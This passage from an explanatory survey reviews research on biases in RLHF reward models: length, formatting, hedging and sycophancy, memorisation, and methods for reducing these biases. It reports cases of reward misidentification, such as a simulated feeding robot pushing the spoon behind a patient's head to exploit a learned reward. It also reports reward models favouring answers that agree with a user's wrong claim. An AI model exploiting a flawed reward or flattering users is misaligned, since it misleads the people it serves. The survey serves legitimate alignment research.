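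Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer and 57% on pairs where it was shorter. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second kept rising with the logarithm of the data size. The models' choices also became less correlated with length and formatting as training data and parameter count grew. When the researchers used these models for best-of-N selection, the average length of the selected responses gradually fell, and the 72-billion-parameter model selected shorter responses than the 7-billion one.

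The theorem does not rule out these results, because it holds the features fixed and lets training change only their weights. Training a large language model can also improve the features themselves. In the worked example, that would mean raising the accuracy of the quality estimate from 70% towards 85%, at which point the quality estimate outweighs the surface feature when the two conflict. Wang and colleagues did not measure this directly, but they suggest a similar explanation, in which the minority of pairs with a shorter winner forces the model to find a deeper pattern that fits both those pairs and the majority.

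More data of the same kind can therefore help a large model, but slowly. Fifteen million pairs is about 64 times the size of Community Alignment, and few developers could pay people to produce that many comparisons. Even at this scale, the models' choices still correlated more strongly with length than the voters' choices did. The extra data also did not reduce the models' loss on tests of subjective preference, such as votes from Chatbot Arena. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those tests favour longer answers, which would penalise a model for relying less on length.

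### Many rewards fit the same comparisons

In the worked example, the shorter response wins in 20% of pairs, so the data contain evidence against the rule "prefer the longer response". If the better response were longer in every pair, that rule would fit the comparisons as well as "prefer the better response", however many pairs there were. This ambiguity is more serious than the arbitrary constant in the Bradley-Terry model, because two rewards that agree on every training pair can still disagree about a new one, whereas the constant never affects which response wins.

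In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this problem. Causal confusion means a model relies on something correlated with the goal instead of the goal itself. They used simulated robots, for which they could write down the true reward, generate preferences from it and later check what the learned reward had missed.

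One robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face, where moving it back towards the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to minimise the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the absolute distance. The signed difference becomes negative behind the mouth, so the robot trained on this reward tried to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

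Tien and colleagues trained each reward model on 52,326 preference pairs and tested it on pairs left out of training. They then compared robots trained on the learned reward with robots trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
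| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for the failed behaviour than for the successful behaviour, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures. Under the learned reward for the feeding task, the robot trained on that reward scored 277, while the robot trained on the true reward scored 124. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High speed was weakly correlated with success in the training examples, but none of them showed a robot spinning like that.

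Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. Random errors in the preference labels made performance much worse while test accuracy stayed high. For the itching task, more data, a larger reward model, perfect labels and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added an input recording whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The reward model already had the information to work this out but hadn't learned to combine it, so, as in the worked example, it relied on a crude clue because the right one was hard to compute.

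A robot spinning its arm differs greatly from a chatbot padding its answers, and these reward models were tiny networks with two hidden layers, but similar confusions occur elsewhere in machine learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right during training and the software learned to run right instead of to get the coin. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) adapted Tien and colleagues' causal diagram to language, with length as the correlated feature. They scored 4,000 chatbot responses with an ordinary reward model and found a strong correlation between reward and length. They noted that a model relying on length can do well on held-out pairs because those pairs have the same correlation as the training data.

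Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much language reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each copy as a reward model five times, again with different seeds. On both tasks that used preference pairs, summarisation and helpful dialogue, the 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

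Some of those disagreements must be harmless, since several of the 16 responses may be about equally good. But models from other pretraining runs also gave the selected responses significantly lower rewards than the model that had selected them, so each model was partly selecting for its own errors. The models all shared other errors. In an example from Eisenstein and colleagues, every model in a group gave a high reward to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the question. Random seeds explain why reward models differ, but a mistake that every model makes more likely comes from something they share, such as the preference data.

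### What reward models memorise

A reward model with enough parameters can also deal with the pairs that contradict its shortcut by memorising them one at a time. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets, arranged so that each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They then calculated

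counterfactual memorisation = E[P(chosen wins) | pair in training] − E[P(chosen wins) | pair held out]

Here P(chosen wins) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model assigns to the person's actual choice, and E is the average over the relevant subsets. If a pair averages 0.9 when it is in the training data and 0.3 when it is not, its memorisation is 0.6. A pair that averages 0.9 either way has a memorisation of zero, because the model can predict it from the rest of the training data. Most pairs had a memorisation near zero. All of a person's pairs went in or out of the training data together, so a model could not predict a left-out pair by learning that person's taste from their other choices.

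To find out what made pairs easy or hard to predict, Verhoeven and colleagues used software to label each response with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and compliance with the request. They added the datasets' own information about users and models, and trained a small neural network to predict the three quantities in the formula. The network explained 56% of the variation in the probabilities for seen pairs in PRISM and 63% in Community Alignment. The figures were 52% and 38% for held-out pairs, and 39% and 33% for memorisation. They then used SHAP values, a standard technique, to divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it.

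The first finding of Verhoeven and colleagues is that reward models memorise mostly easy pairs. The margin, which is how strongly people preferred one response to the other, had about three times as much influence on predictions for seen pairs as for held-out pairs in PRISM, and more than twice as much in Community Alignment. The researchers argue that a good reward model would apply general rules to the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. They suspect that the cause is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps pushing the two scores apart even when they are already in the right order.

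The PRISM result follows partly from the training method, because Verhoeven and colleagues added the participants' own margins to the training loss for that dataset. In Community Alignment, people only picked a favourite, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the margins from prompts that several people had answered. The pattern also appears there, which makes it more credible.

The second finding is that reward models also pick up accidents of how researchers built each dataset. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward model was not given the models' names, but it could recognise their styles. It did much worse on held-out pairs in which a usually popular model had lost, and it had to memorise such exceptions in training. Recognising a popular model's style predicts ratings fairly well within PRISM, because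 participants did prefer some models to others, but it is much less useful for judging responses from models outside the 21.

In Community Alignment, reward models were much worse at predicting held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these people didn't differ from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. They conclude that the models had memorised a trait of this group through its prompts and choices. But people in this group may simply have different tastes, which a model trained mostly on other people would predict badly. These data aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart, and the second would be a failure to represent a group of users rather than a quirk of the dataset.

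Features such as length and complexity influenced the reward models' predictions more than twice as much on held-out PRISM pairs as on pairs seen in training. The models usually predicted unseen choices correctly when the person chose the longer response, but often had to memorise pairs in which the person chose the shorter one. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the chosen response was typically brief, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised easily to pairs in which the person chose a response that did what they had asked, but had to memorise pairs in which the person preferred a refusal.

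This suggests that a reward model can reach a low training loss while still relying on a shortcut. It gets the exceptions right because it has memorized them, but it judges unfamiliar pairs by length and compliance. Flattery contributed little overall, although the models had trouble with held-out pairs in which only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question.

The experiment has several limits. The reward models had only one billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted only about 2% as many parameters as the full model contains. A check on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs gave very similar results, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above ten billion parameters. The trend in *WorldPM* gives some reason to expect larger models to depend less on length. To study memorisation, the researchers deliberately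 trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy peaked after one, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and then fell to 63% and 69%. A developer who stopped at the peak would probably see less memorisation. Each pair was held out only five times, so the estimates are noisy. The results also show only which features are associated with memorisation, not which features the reward model uses.

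### How little biased data it takes

Showing that a feature in the data causes a bias requires changing the data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every example that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of counterfactual pairs, in which the responses differed only in that formatting, and always marked the formatted version as chosen. After training an eight-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture, they tested it on 200 pairs of the same type. A model without a formatting bias would score the formatted version higher in about half the pairs.

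| Biased pairs added, relative to the original data | Formatted version wins: bold | Formatted version wins: lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Zhang and colleagues raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 71.5% with about 100 biased pairs, and the rate for bold text to 88% with about 500. A few hundred such pairs can create a new bias because each one isolates a single feature, whereas millions of ordinary pairs may barely reduce a model's reliance on length. If two responses have the same words and only one has a list, only the list can explain the label. Zhang and colleagues had also removed all other examples of the format, so nothing in the remaining data could counter the bias.

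The small preference for bold text before any biased pairs were added is harder to explain. The reward model may have kept it from its earlier training as a chatbot, or learned it from something related to bold text in the remaining pairs. It may also be partly chance, since a model with no preference would produce a gap that large in about one test in 25.

In real preference data, a response with bold text usually differs from the other response in many other ways, and people sometimes choose the plain one, so 500 ordinary pairs with bold winners would presumably have a much weaker effect. The risk is greater when a developer produces pairs automatically, for example by asking a language model to improve existing responses and marking the improved versions as chosen. If the rewriting model adds a list every time, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to responses with lists.

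## How strongly do current reward models depend on surface features?

A reward model's scores can rise with length even if the model gives length no weight, because longer responses may also contain more facts or have a clearer layout. To measure the model's dependence on length, a researcher has to change only the length of a response, which is difficult.

### Changing one feature at a time

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* that comparing the average rewards of responses with and without a feature can mislead about how much a reward model depends on that feature. For example, if the negative reviews in a test set contain more typos than the positive ones, the comparison will show a large effect of sentiment even if the model responds only to the typos.

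Reber and colleagues instead define the effect of a feature as

effect = E[ r(x, y with the feature) − r(x, y without it) ]

where the two versions of the response y form a perfect counterfactual pair. A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions. Reber and colleagues therefore asked the language model GPT-4o to write the other, changing only the feature in question.

GPT-4o changed other things anyway. In one test, the feature was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see" and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", corrected the typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points. The researchers then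 had GPT-4o rewrite the corrected review to start with "It" again, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, gives the correct effect of zero.

Rewriting twice works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the feature. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, because a longer version has to add content and a shorter one has to leave some out. Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time and found a much smaller effect of length than in the simple comparison. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

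### The early findings on length

Much of the early evidence for length bias was correlational. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a language model was told to write one good response and one bad one. The researchers then sampled eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set.

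| Dataset | Correlation between reward and length | Preference pairs in which the longer response won | Reward model's pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 63.1% | 80% |

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes differences between topics, but a longer answer to the same question may still be a better one.

The preference labels suggest that the models were rewarding length itself. In WebGPT, the longer response won only 55.7% of the time, the weakest imbalance of the three datasets, yet the reward model's scores followed length most closely there. The model was also least accurate on WebGPT, which fits the earlier worked example of a reward model that relies more on length when it can't measure quality well. Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' confidence on individual pairs during training. On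 most pairs, the model gave the two responses similar scores. When it confidently scored the wrong response higher, that response was usually the longer one.

### Five features, exaggerated on purpose

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double-rewriting method to test five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they chose questions about language-processing research, which need specific answers.

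GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to tone the feature down. The test compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers, because the questions required expert knowledge.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and three general chat models acting as judges. On average, the models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and the choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

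The results behind these averages vary widely by feature. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models were roughly neutral about jargon, which people clearly disliked. The models also chose vague answers about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but so did people. People chose flattering answers in about 50% of pairs. The reward models chose them slightly less often, while the chat models chose them in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

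A disagreement rate of 40% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the reward models and people had chosen independently, at the rates above, they would have disagreed on 49% of the jargon pairs. They actually disagreed on over 50%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which jargon-heavy answers people would accept. For structure, independent choices would have produced 19% disagreement, and the actual figure was around 13% to 15%. Most of the agreement on structure therefore comes from people and models both nearly always choosing the structured version.

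The human majorities were also often narrow. For length, Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a two-to-one vote as two thirds agreement. This implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six, so some of the models' apparent errors must come from noise in the human votes. However, random voting would push people's choices towards 50%, so it can't explain why they chose the longer version only a third of the time.

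All four reward models were trained on the same dataset, released by the company Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its preference pairs. When only one response was structured, it had won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it had won 54.4% of the time. These imbalances could have taught the models to favour both features. This explanation is weaker for length. Length correlated with the labels in this sample about as much as it did with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter version. The models' preference for padding may have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the language models they were built on.

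### Why people in PRISM rated longer answers higher

In PRISM, length was the feature most strongly associated with higher ratings, yet most of the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study rejected the longer version. The most likely reason is that the extra words added information in PRISM but little in the other study. PRISM's participants compared natural answers from different models, and longer answers usually contained more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which is close to asking for padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an analysis that similarly concludes that longer responses win comparisons mainly because they contain more information.

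The answers also started at different lengths. Because of PRISM's 50-word limit, the median answer in Chen and colleagues' sample had only 57 words. An extra sentence is often useful in an answer that short. GPT-4o had no such limit, and another paragraph is less useful to people who already have a full answer.

The judges had different tasks as well. PRISM's participants rated replies to their own messages. Bharadwaj and colleagues hired people who had passed an assessment for AI-related tasks, showed them answers to other people's questions and asked for a detailed written justification. This may have made the hired judges read more closely and notice more padding.

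The rewriting also changed more than length. In one of the paper's examples, the plain phrase "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training", and the longer version added advice about exercising for 30 minutes a day. Some people may have rejected the pompous style rather than the length.

No one has run the two studies with the same answers and the same judges, so the relative importance of these differences is unknown. But the two results are compatible. People can want more information and still dislike padding, and a reward model trained mostly on natural answers may not have learned to distinguish information from padding.

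### Newer reward models can penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three belong to Skywork's newer V2 series, and one comes from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth, built on the language model DeBERTa, dates from 2023 and provides an older comparison.

Their length test used school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer without changing whether its answer is correct. A language model solved each problem repeatedly, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution much more verbosely, averaging 477 words. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would rank the original and the verbose version above the incorrect solution equally often.

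| Reward model | Correct solution wins: original | Correct solution wins: padded | Correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The older model is biased toward length. It couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it appeared to judge mathematics well when the correct solutions were padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Padding lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, leaving it only slightly better than guessing. Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. It is therefore no longer generally true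 that reward models prefer long answers.

A reward model can reasonably penalise padding, since people also tend to prefer the shorter version, but it makes a mistake when it scores a padded correct solution below a wrong one. However, Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution only once, so they could not cancel out the side effects of rewriting. The model that wrote the padded versions had only eight billion parameters and may have introduced errors into the working, which a good reward model should penalise.

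The last column of the table shows that a correlation can be badly misleading. On RewardBench 2, a standard set of test questions for reward models, all five models gave higher rewards to longer responses on average, including the four that penalised padding. This may be partly because the correlation mixes responses to different prompts, and responses to prompts that call for long answers may simply receive higher scores.

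When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same open-ended prompt, the correlations were much smaller, from −0.06 for the AllenAI model to 0.17 for DeBERTa. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 within prompts. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used responses from different models and datasets.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the underlying point precisely. They define a reward model's reliance on a feature by fitting the best linear approximation to its rewards. For a single feature φ, this gives

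reliance = E[φ · r] / E[φ²]

where E is the average over the test responses. Different test responses give different averages, so the result describes a reward model together with a test set. A model can rely on length in one set of responses and show no reliance, or the opposite, in another.

General chat models used as judges also differ in the direction of their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) adds filler to responses and measures whether the judge then prefers the longer version (positive score) or the shorter one (negative score). It reports +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are too close to zero to be sure of their direction. More elaborate judging instructions moved GPT-4o to between +0.26 and +0.28, so a judge's length bias can depend on how the instructions are worded.

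### Hedging and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested hedging with almost ideal counterfactual pairs. In each pair, one response says "The answer is" and gives the answer, while the other puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. They ran the test on four question sets, covering mathematics, general knowledge, academic subjects and a mixture of reasoning tasks.

A reward model should score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one, and both above a wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

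If both answers are wrong, the hedged one is better because it at least warns the reader, but the reward models usually scored it lower. In mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged answer in fewer than 1% of such pairs. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the AllenAI model on general-knowledge questions, where it chose the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time. The bias is in the same direction as the one Hosking and colleagues found in people, who overestimate the number of factual errors in cautious responses. But Fein and colleagues used one stock phrase in very short answers, and a hedge that explained what was uncertain might score higher.

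To test agreement, the researchers selected questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, meaning that it scored the correct option highest. They then added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and counted how often the reward model scored agreement with the user higher.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
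|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 30.8% |

Hedging reduced DeBERTa's accuracy the least, but its accuracy on these questions was already close to chance. It preferred responses that agreed with the user about as often when the user was right (60.2%) as when the user was wrong. The AllenAI model chose the agreeing response 99.6% of the time when the user was right, so its 58.3% rate when the user was wrong seems to reflect a real preference for agreement.

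These results and Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that reward models choose flattery no more often than people do can both be true. Bharadwaj and colleagues made the tone of an answer more agreeable, while Fein and colleagues made the answer wrong so that it agreed with the user. A reward model can give no extra credit for compliments and still prefer an answer that repeats a user's false claim.

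### Answer order and the styles of particular models

All five reward models were also sensitive to the order in which a question listed its possible answers. This order is part of the prompt rather than a surface feature of the response, but it is just as irrelevant to quality. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models favoured the first over the last. The size of the effect varied widely. When the options appeared in a sentence, moving the correct one between first and last place changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24.3 percentage points in mathematics, but by less than four in each of the other three question sets.

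Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. They scored each of 4,800 responses by how probable the text was under one language model, compared with the median for nine others. A high score means that the response resembles that model's writing more than the others'. They then correlated these scores with the rewards.

The correlation between a reward model's scores and a text's resemblance to a given language model's output was weak on average, at around 0.1 in either direction, but some correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Reward models did not clearly favour the language model they were built from. For example, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rewards correlated more with the style of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17) than with that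 of its own base model, Qwen3-8B (0.06).

Fein and colleagues describe these correlations as contamination of the rewards by style. That conclusion is too strong, because Qwen2.5-7B may write better answers than some of the other models, in which case text that resembles its output deserves a higher reward. Reber and colleagues warn about this kind of simple comparison. A fair test would compare the rewards for the same answer rewritten in several models' styles.

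### Which biases recur across models

The penalty for hedging is the most consistent of these biases. Siding with a user's wrong answer also appeared in every model that Fein and colleagues tested. Sensitivity to answer order is common too, but its size depends heavily on the subject. Some models favor longer responses and others favor shorter ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models strongly prefer structured responses, but people share this preference, so it is weak evidence of a fault.

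Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence when the models share an origin. Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models all learned from one dataset, and three of Fein and colleagues' five share a training procedure. The most informative comparison is between Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B, which both started from Llama 3.1 8B but went through different reward training. Padding lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 25 points and the Skywork model's by 7.5. The AllenAI model also favored responses that agreed with mistaken users almost twice as often. Because the starting point was the same, these differences must come from the training data or how the developers used it. The hedging penalty was similar in both models, which suggests that its cause is common to the two training procedures or was already present in Llama.

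These reward models are all public and fairly small, so the exact figures may not apply to the ones that large AI companies use internally, but the general problem probably does. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that reward models can pick up labelling artefacts and unintended biases from large, noisy datasets, and they give sycophancy as an example.

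Tests with counterfactual pairs also cover only the features that researchers think of. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes an automated search for biases in Skywork-V2-8B that did not start from a fixed list of features. The search found that the model often mistakenly favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.

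## How can this dependence be reduced?

Developers can reduce a reward model's dependence on a surface feature, which researchers call debiasing, by changing the preference pairs, the training loss, the finished scores or the model's internal activations. All of these methods are hard to calibrate because longer and better-formatted answers often are better, and the preference labels don't show how much of the preference for them reflects quality. A correction can therefore be too weak to remove the bias or so strong that it creates the opposite one.

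### Changing the preference pairs

The most direct way to lower a reward model's weight on a surface feature is to add a different kind of training pair, since more pairs of the same kind do little. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had tested (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness). They searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither response showed the feature. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate the feature, and added the new pair to the training data with the original chosen response still marked as chosen. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data close to real conversations, and fine-tuned the reward models on the combined set.

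On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

The method can overshoot because the response with the feature loses in every new pair. In the earlier worked example, the longer response won 80 of every 100 pairs, which gave length a weight of ln(80/20), or 1.39. Adding 60 pairs in which the shorter response wins makes the count 80 to 80 and the weight zero. Adding 100 makes the count 80 to 120 and the weight −0.41, so the reward model penalises length. These figures assume that the model judges quality equally well in the new pairs. The reward models had favoured structure and flattery no more than people did, so there was no excess to remove for those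 features.

Moya and colleagues, whose theorem explains how preference training picks up spurious features, propose adding pairs of equally good responses that differ only in those features and labelling them as ties. The loss on a tie is lowest when both responses get the same reward, so ties pull those features' weights towards zero and never past it. But someone still has to know which features to vary and write the pairs.

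Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, create ties without writing any new text. For each prompt, they borrow the chosen and rejected responses from two other randomly picked prompts. This gives the prompt six responses, which form 15 pairs, including the original pair. Eight pairs match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response is always labelled the winner, even if people had rejected it. The remaining six pairs contain only borrowed responses and are labelled ties. Suppose a question about baking bread has borrowed two answers about tax law, one of them full of bold text. Neither answers the question, so the reward model's loss increases if it scores the bold one higher.

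This method doesn't require researchers to name the feature in advance, which is useful because they keep finding biases they hadn't thought of. Training on the enlarged dataset raised the accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 80.6% to 84.2%.

However, the labelling rules have some odd consequences. Clear writing doesn't depend on the prompt any more than bold text does, so the rules also count a clear answer and a garbled one as a tie when both answer the wrong question. The training data also still includes the original pairs, in which bold text predicts the label. A reward model could therefore learn to ignore bold text in irrelevant answers but keep rewarding it in relevant ones. The higher accuracy suggests that the benefits outweigh these problems, but it doesn't show how much the model still depends on any particular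 feature.

### Changing the training loss

ODIN, a 2024 method by Lichang Chen and colleagues, leaves the preference pairs unchanged and has the reward model output two scores, one for quality and one for length. According to the *RRM* paper by Liu and colleagues, the reward is the sum of the two. Extra loss terms push the length score to track response length and the quality score to be unrelated to it. After training, the developer uses only the quality score.

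Requiring quality to be unrelated to length is a stronger demand than it sounds. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that quality and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, and that extra length does not itself improve a response. With both measured in standard deviations, the best score that has no correlation with length is

score = quality − 0.6 · length

This score penalises length, so a reward can depend on length even when the two are uncorrelated. The score orders only about 80% of pairs correctly, although the model in this example could measure quality perfectly and order all of them. Real reward models measure quality badly enough that removing an undeserved bonus for length may be worth this loss of accuracy, but zero correlation is the wrong target whenever longer responses are better on average.

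Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handle several features at once. (They call their method PRISM, but it has nothing to do with the PRISM dataset.) The developer lists the features to ignore and supplies a way of measuring each one, from a simple character count to a language model that judges tone. The loss for a preference pair becomes

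loss = −log σ(Δr − λ₁K) + λ₂R

where Δr is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. K measures how similar the two responses are in the listed features, from near 0 for very different responses to 1 for identical ones. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the rewards and each feature, calculated over a batch of responses. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms.

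The K term gives more weight to pairs that length can't explain. With Δr = 0.8 and λ₁ = 1, a pair of responses with very different lengths has K close to 0 and a loss of 0.37, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If the responses have the same length, K is 1 and the loss is 0.80, so training pushes their rewards apart harder. This seems sound, because the model can only fit such pairs by finding some other difference between the responses. The R term is open to the same objection as ODIN, since it penalises every correlation with a listed feature, whether or not the correlation is warranted. Ye and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy on preference data that differs from the training data.

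### Correcting the finished scores

The cheapest methods leave the reward model alone and adjust its output. A common one subtracts a fixed penalty for every character, but reward models use different scales, so a penalty that suits one model can have no effect on another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the model's own scores. They assume that

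reward = true reward + bias(length)

and that the true reward is, on average, unrelated to length. If so, the average reward of all responses of a given length reveals the bias at that length, up to a constant, and the developer can subtract it.

The short answer about the president of South Africa has 16 characters and received a reward of 0.4, while the padded one has 117 and received 1.2. Suppose that in a large batch of scored responses, those with about 16 characters have an average reward of 0.1 and those with about 117 have an average of 1.0.

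| Answer | Reward | Average reward at that length | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The short answer now scores slightly higher than the long one. Huang and colleagues estimate the averages with locally weighted regression, which fits a line through responses of similar length, giving the most weight to the closest ones and less to outliers. The method needs no new labels or training, and it corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes a related approach, training a small model to fit a curve relating reward to length.

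The length correction raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of about one point to a gain of 9.22. The typical absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised scores by an average of 2.18 points. Huang and colleagues also applied the correction to formatting by subtracting the reward expected for a given number of headings, lists and bold phrases, which raised scores by an average of 1.86 points.

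If longer answers in the batch really are better, the average reward at each length partly reflects that quality, so the correction removes some of the reward for it. In that case, Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the estimated bias. The developer then has to decide how much of the estimated bias is real.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, independently tested the correction on two reward models. They used RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. For the model FsfairX, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the correct answer did. The correction was far too strong for this model and reversed its bias. For the other model, GRM, the two accuracies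 after the correction were 67.0% and 69.5%, nearly equal, as they would be for a model indifferent to style.

### Editing the model's internals

Before a scalar reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If one direction in this space represents a surface feature, a developer can delete that direction. Fein and colleagues find it by comparing averages. For length, they take the hidden states for verbose correct solutions to mathematics problems and for concise correct solutions to the same problems. They subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to unit size. This gives a direction p, called a probe. They then replace each hidden state h with

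h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how strongly the response expresses the feature, and α sets the strength of the edit, with α = 1 removing the entire component of h along p.

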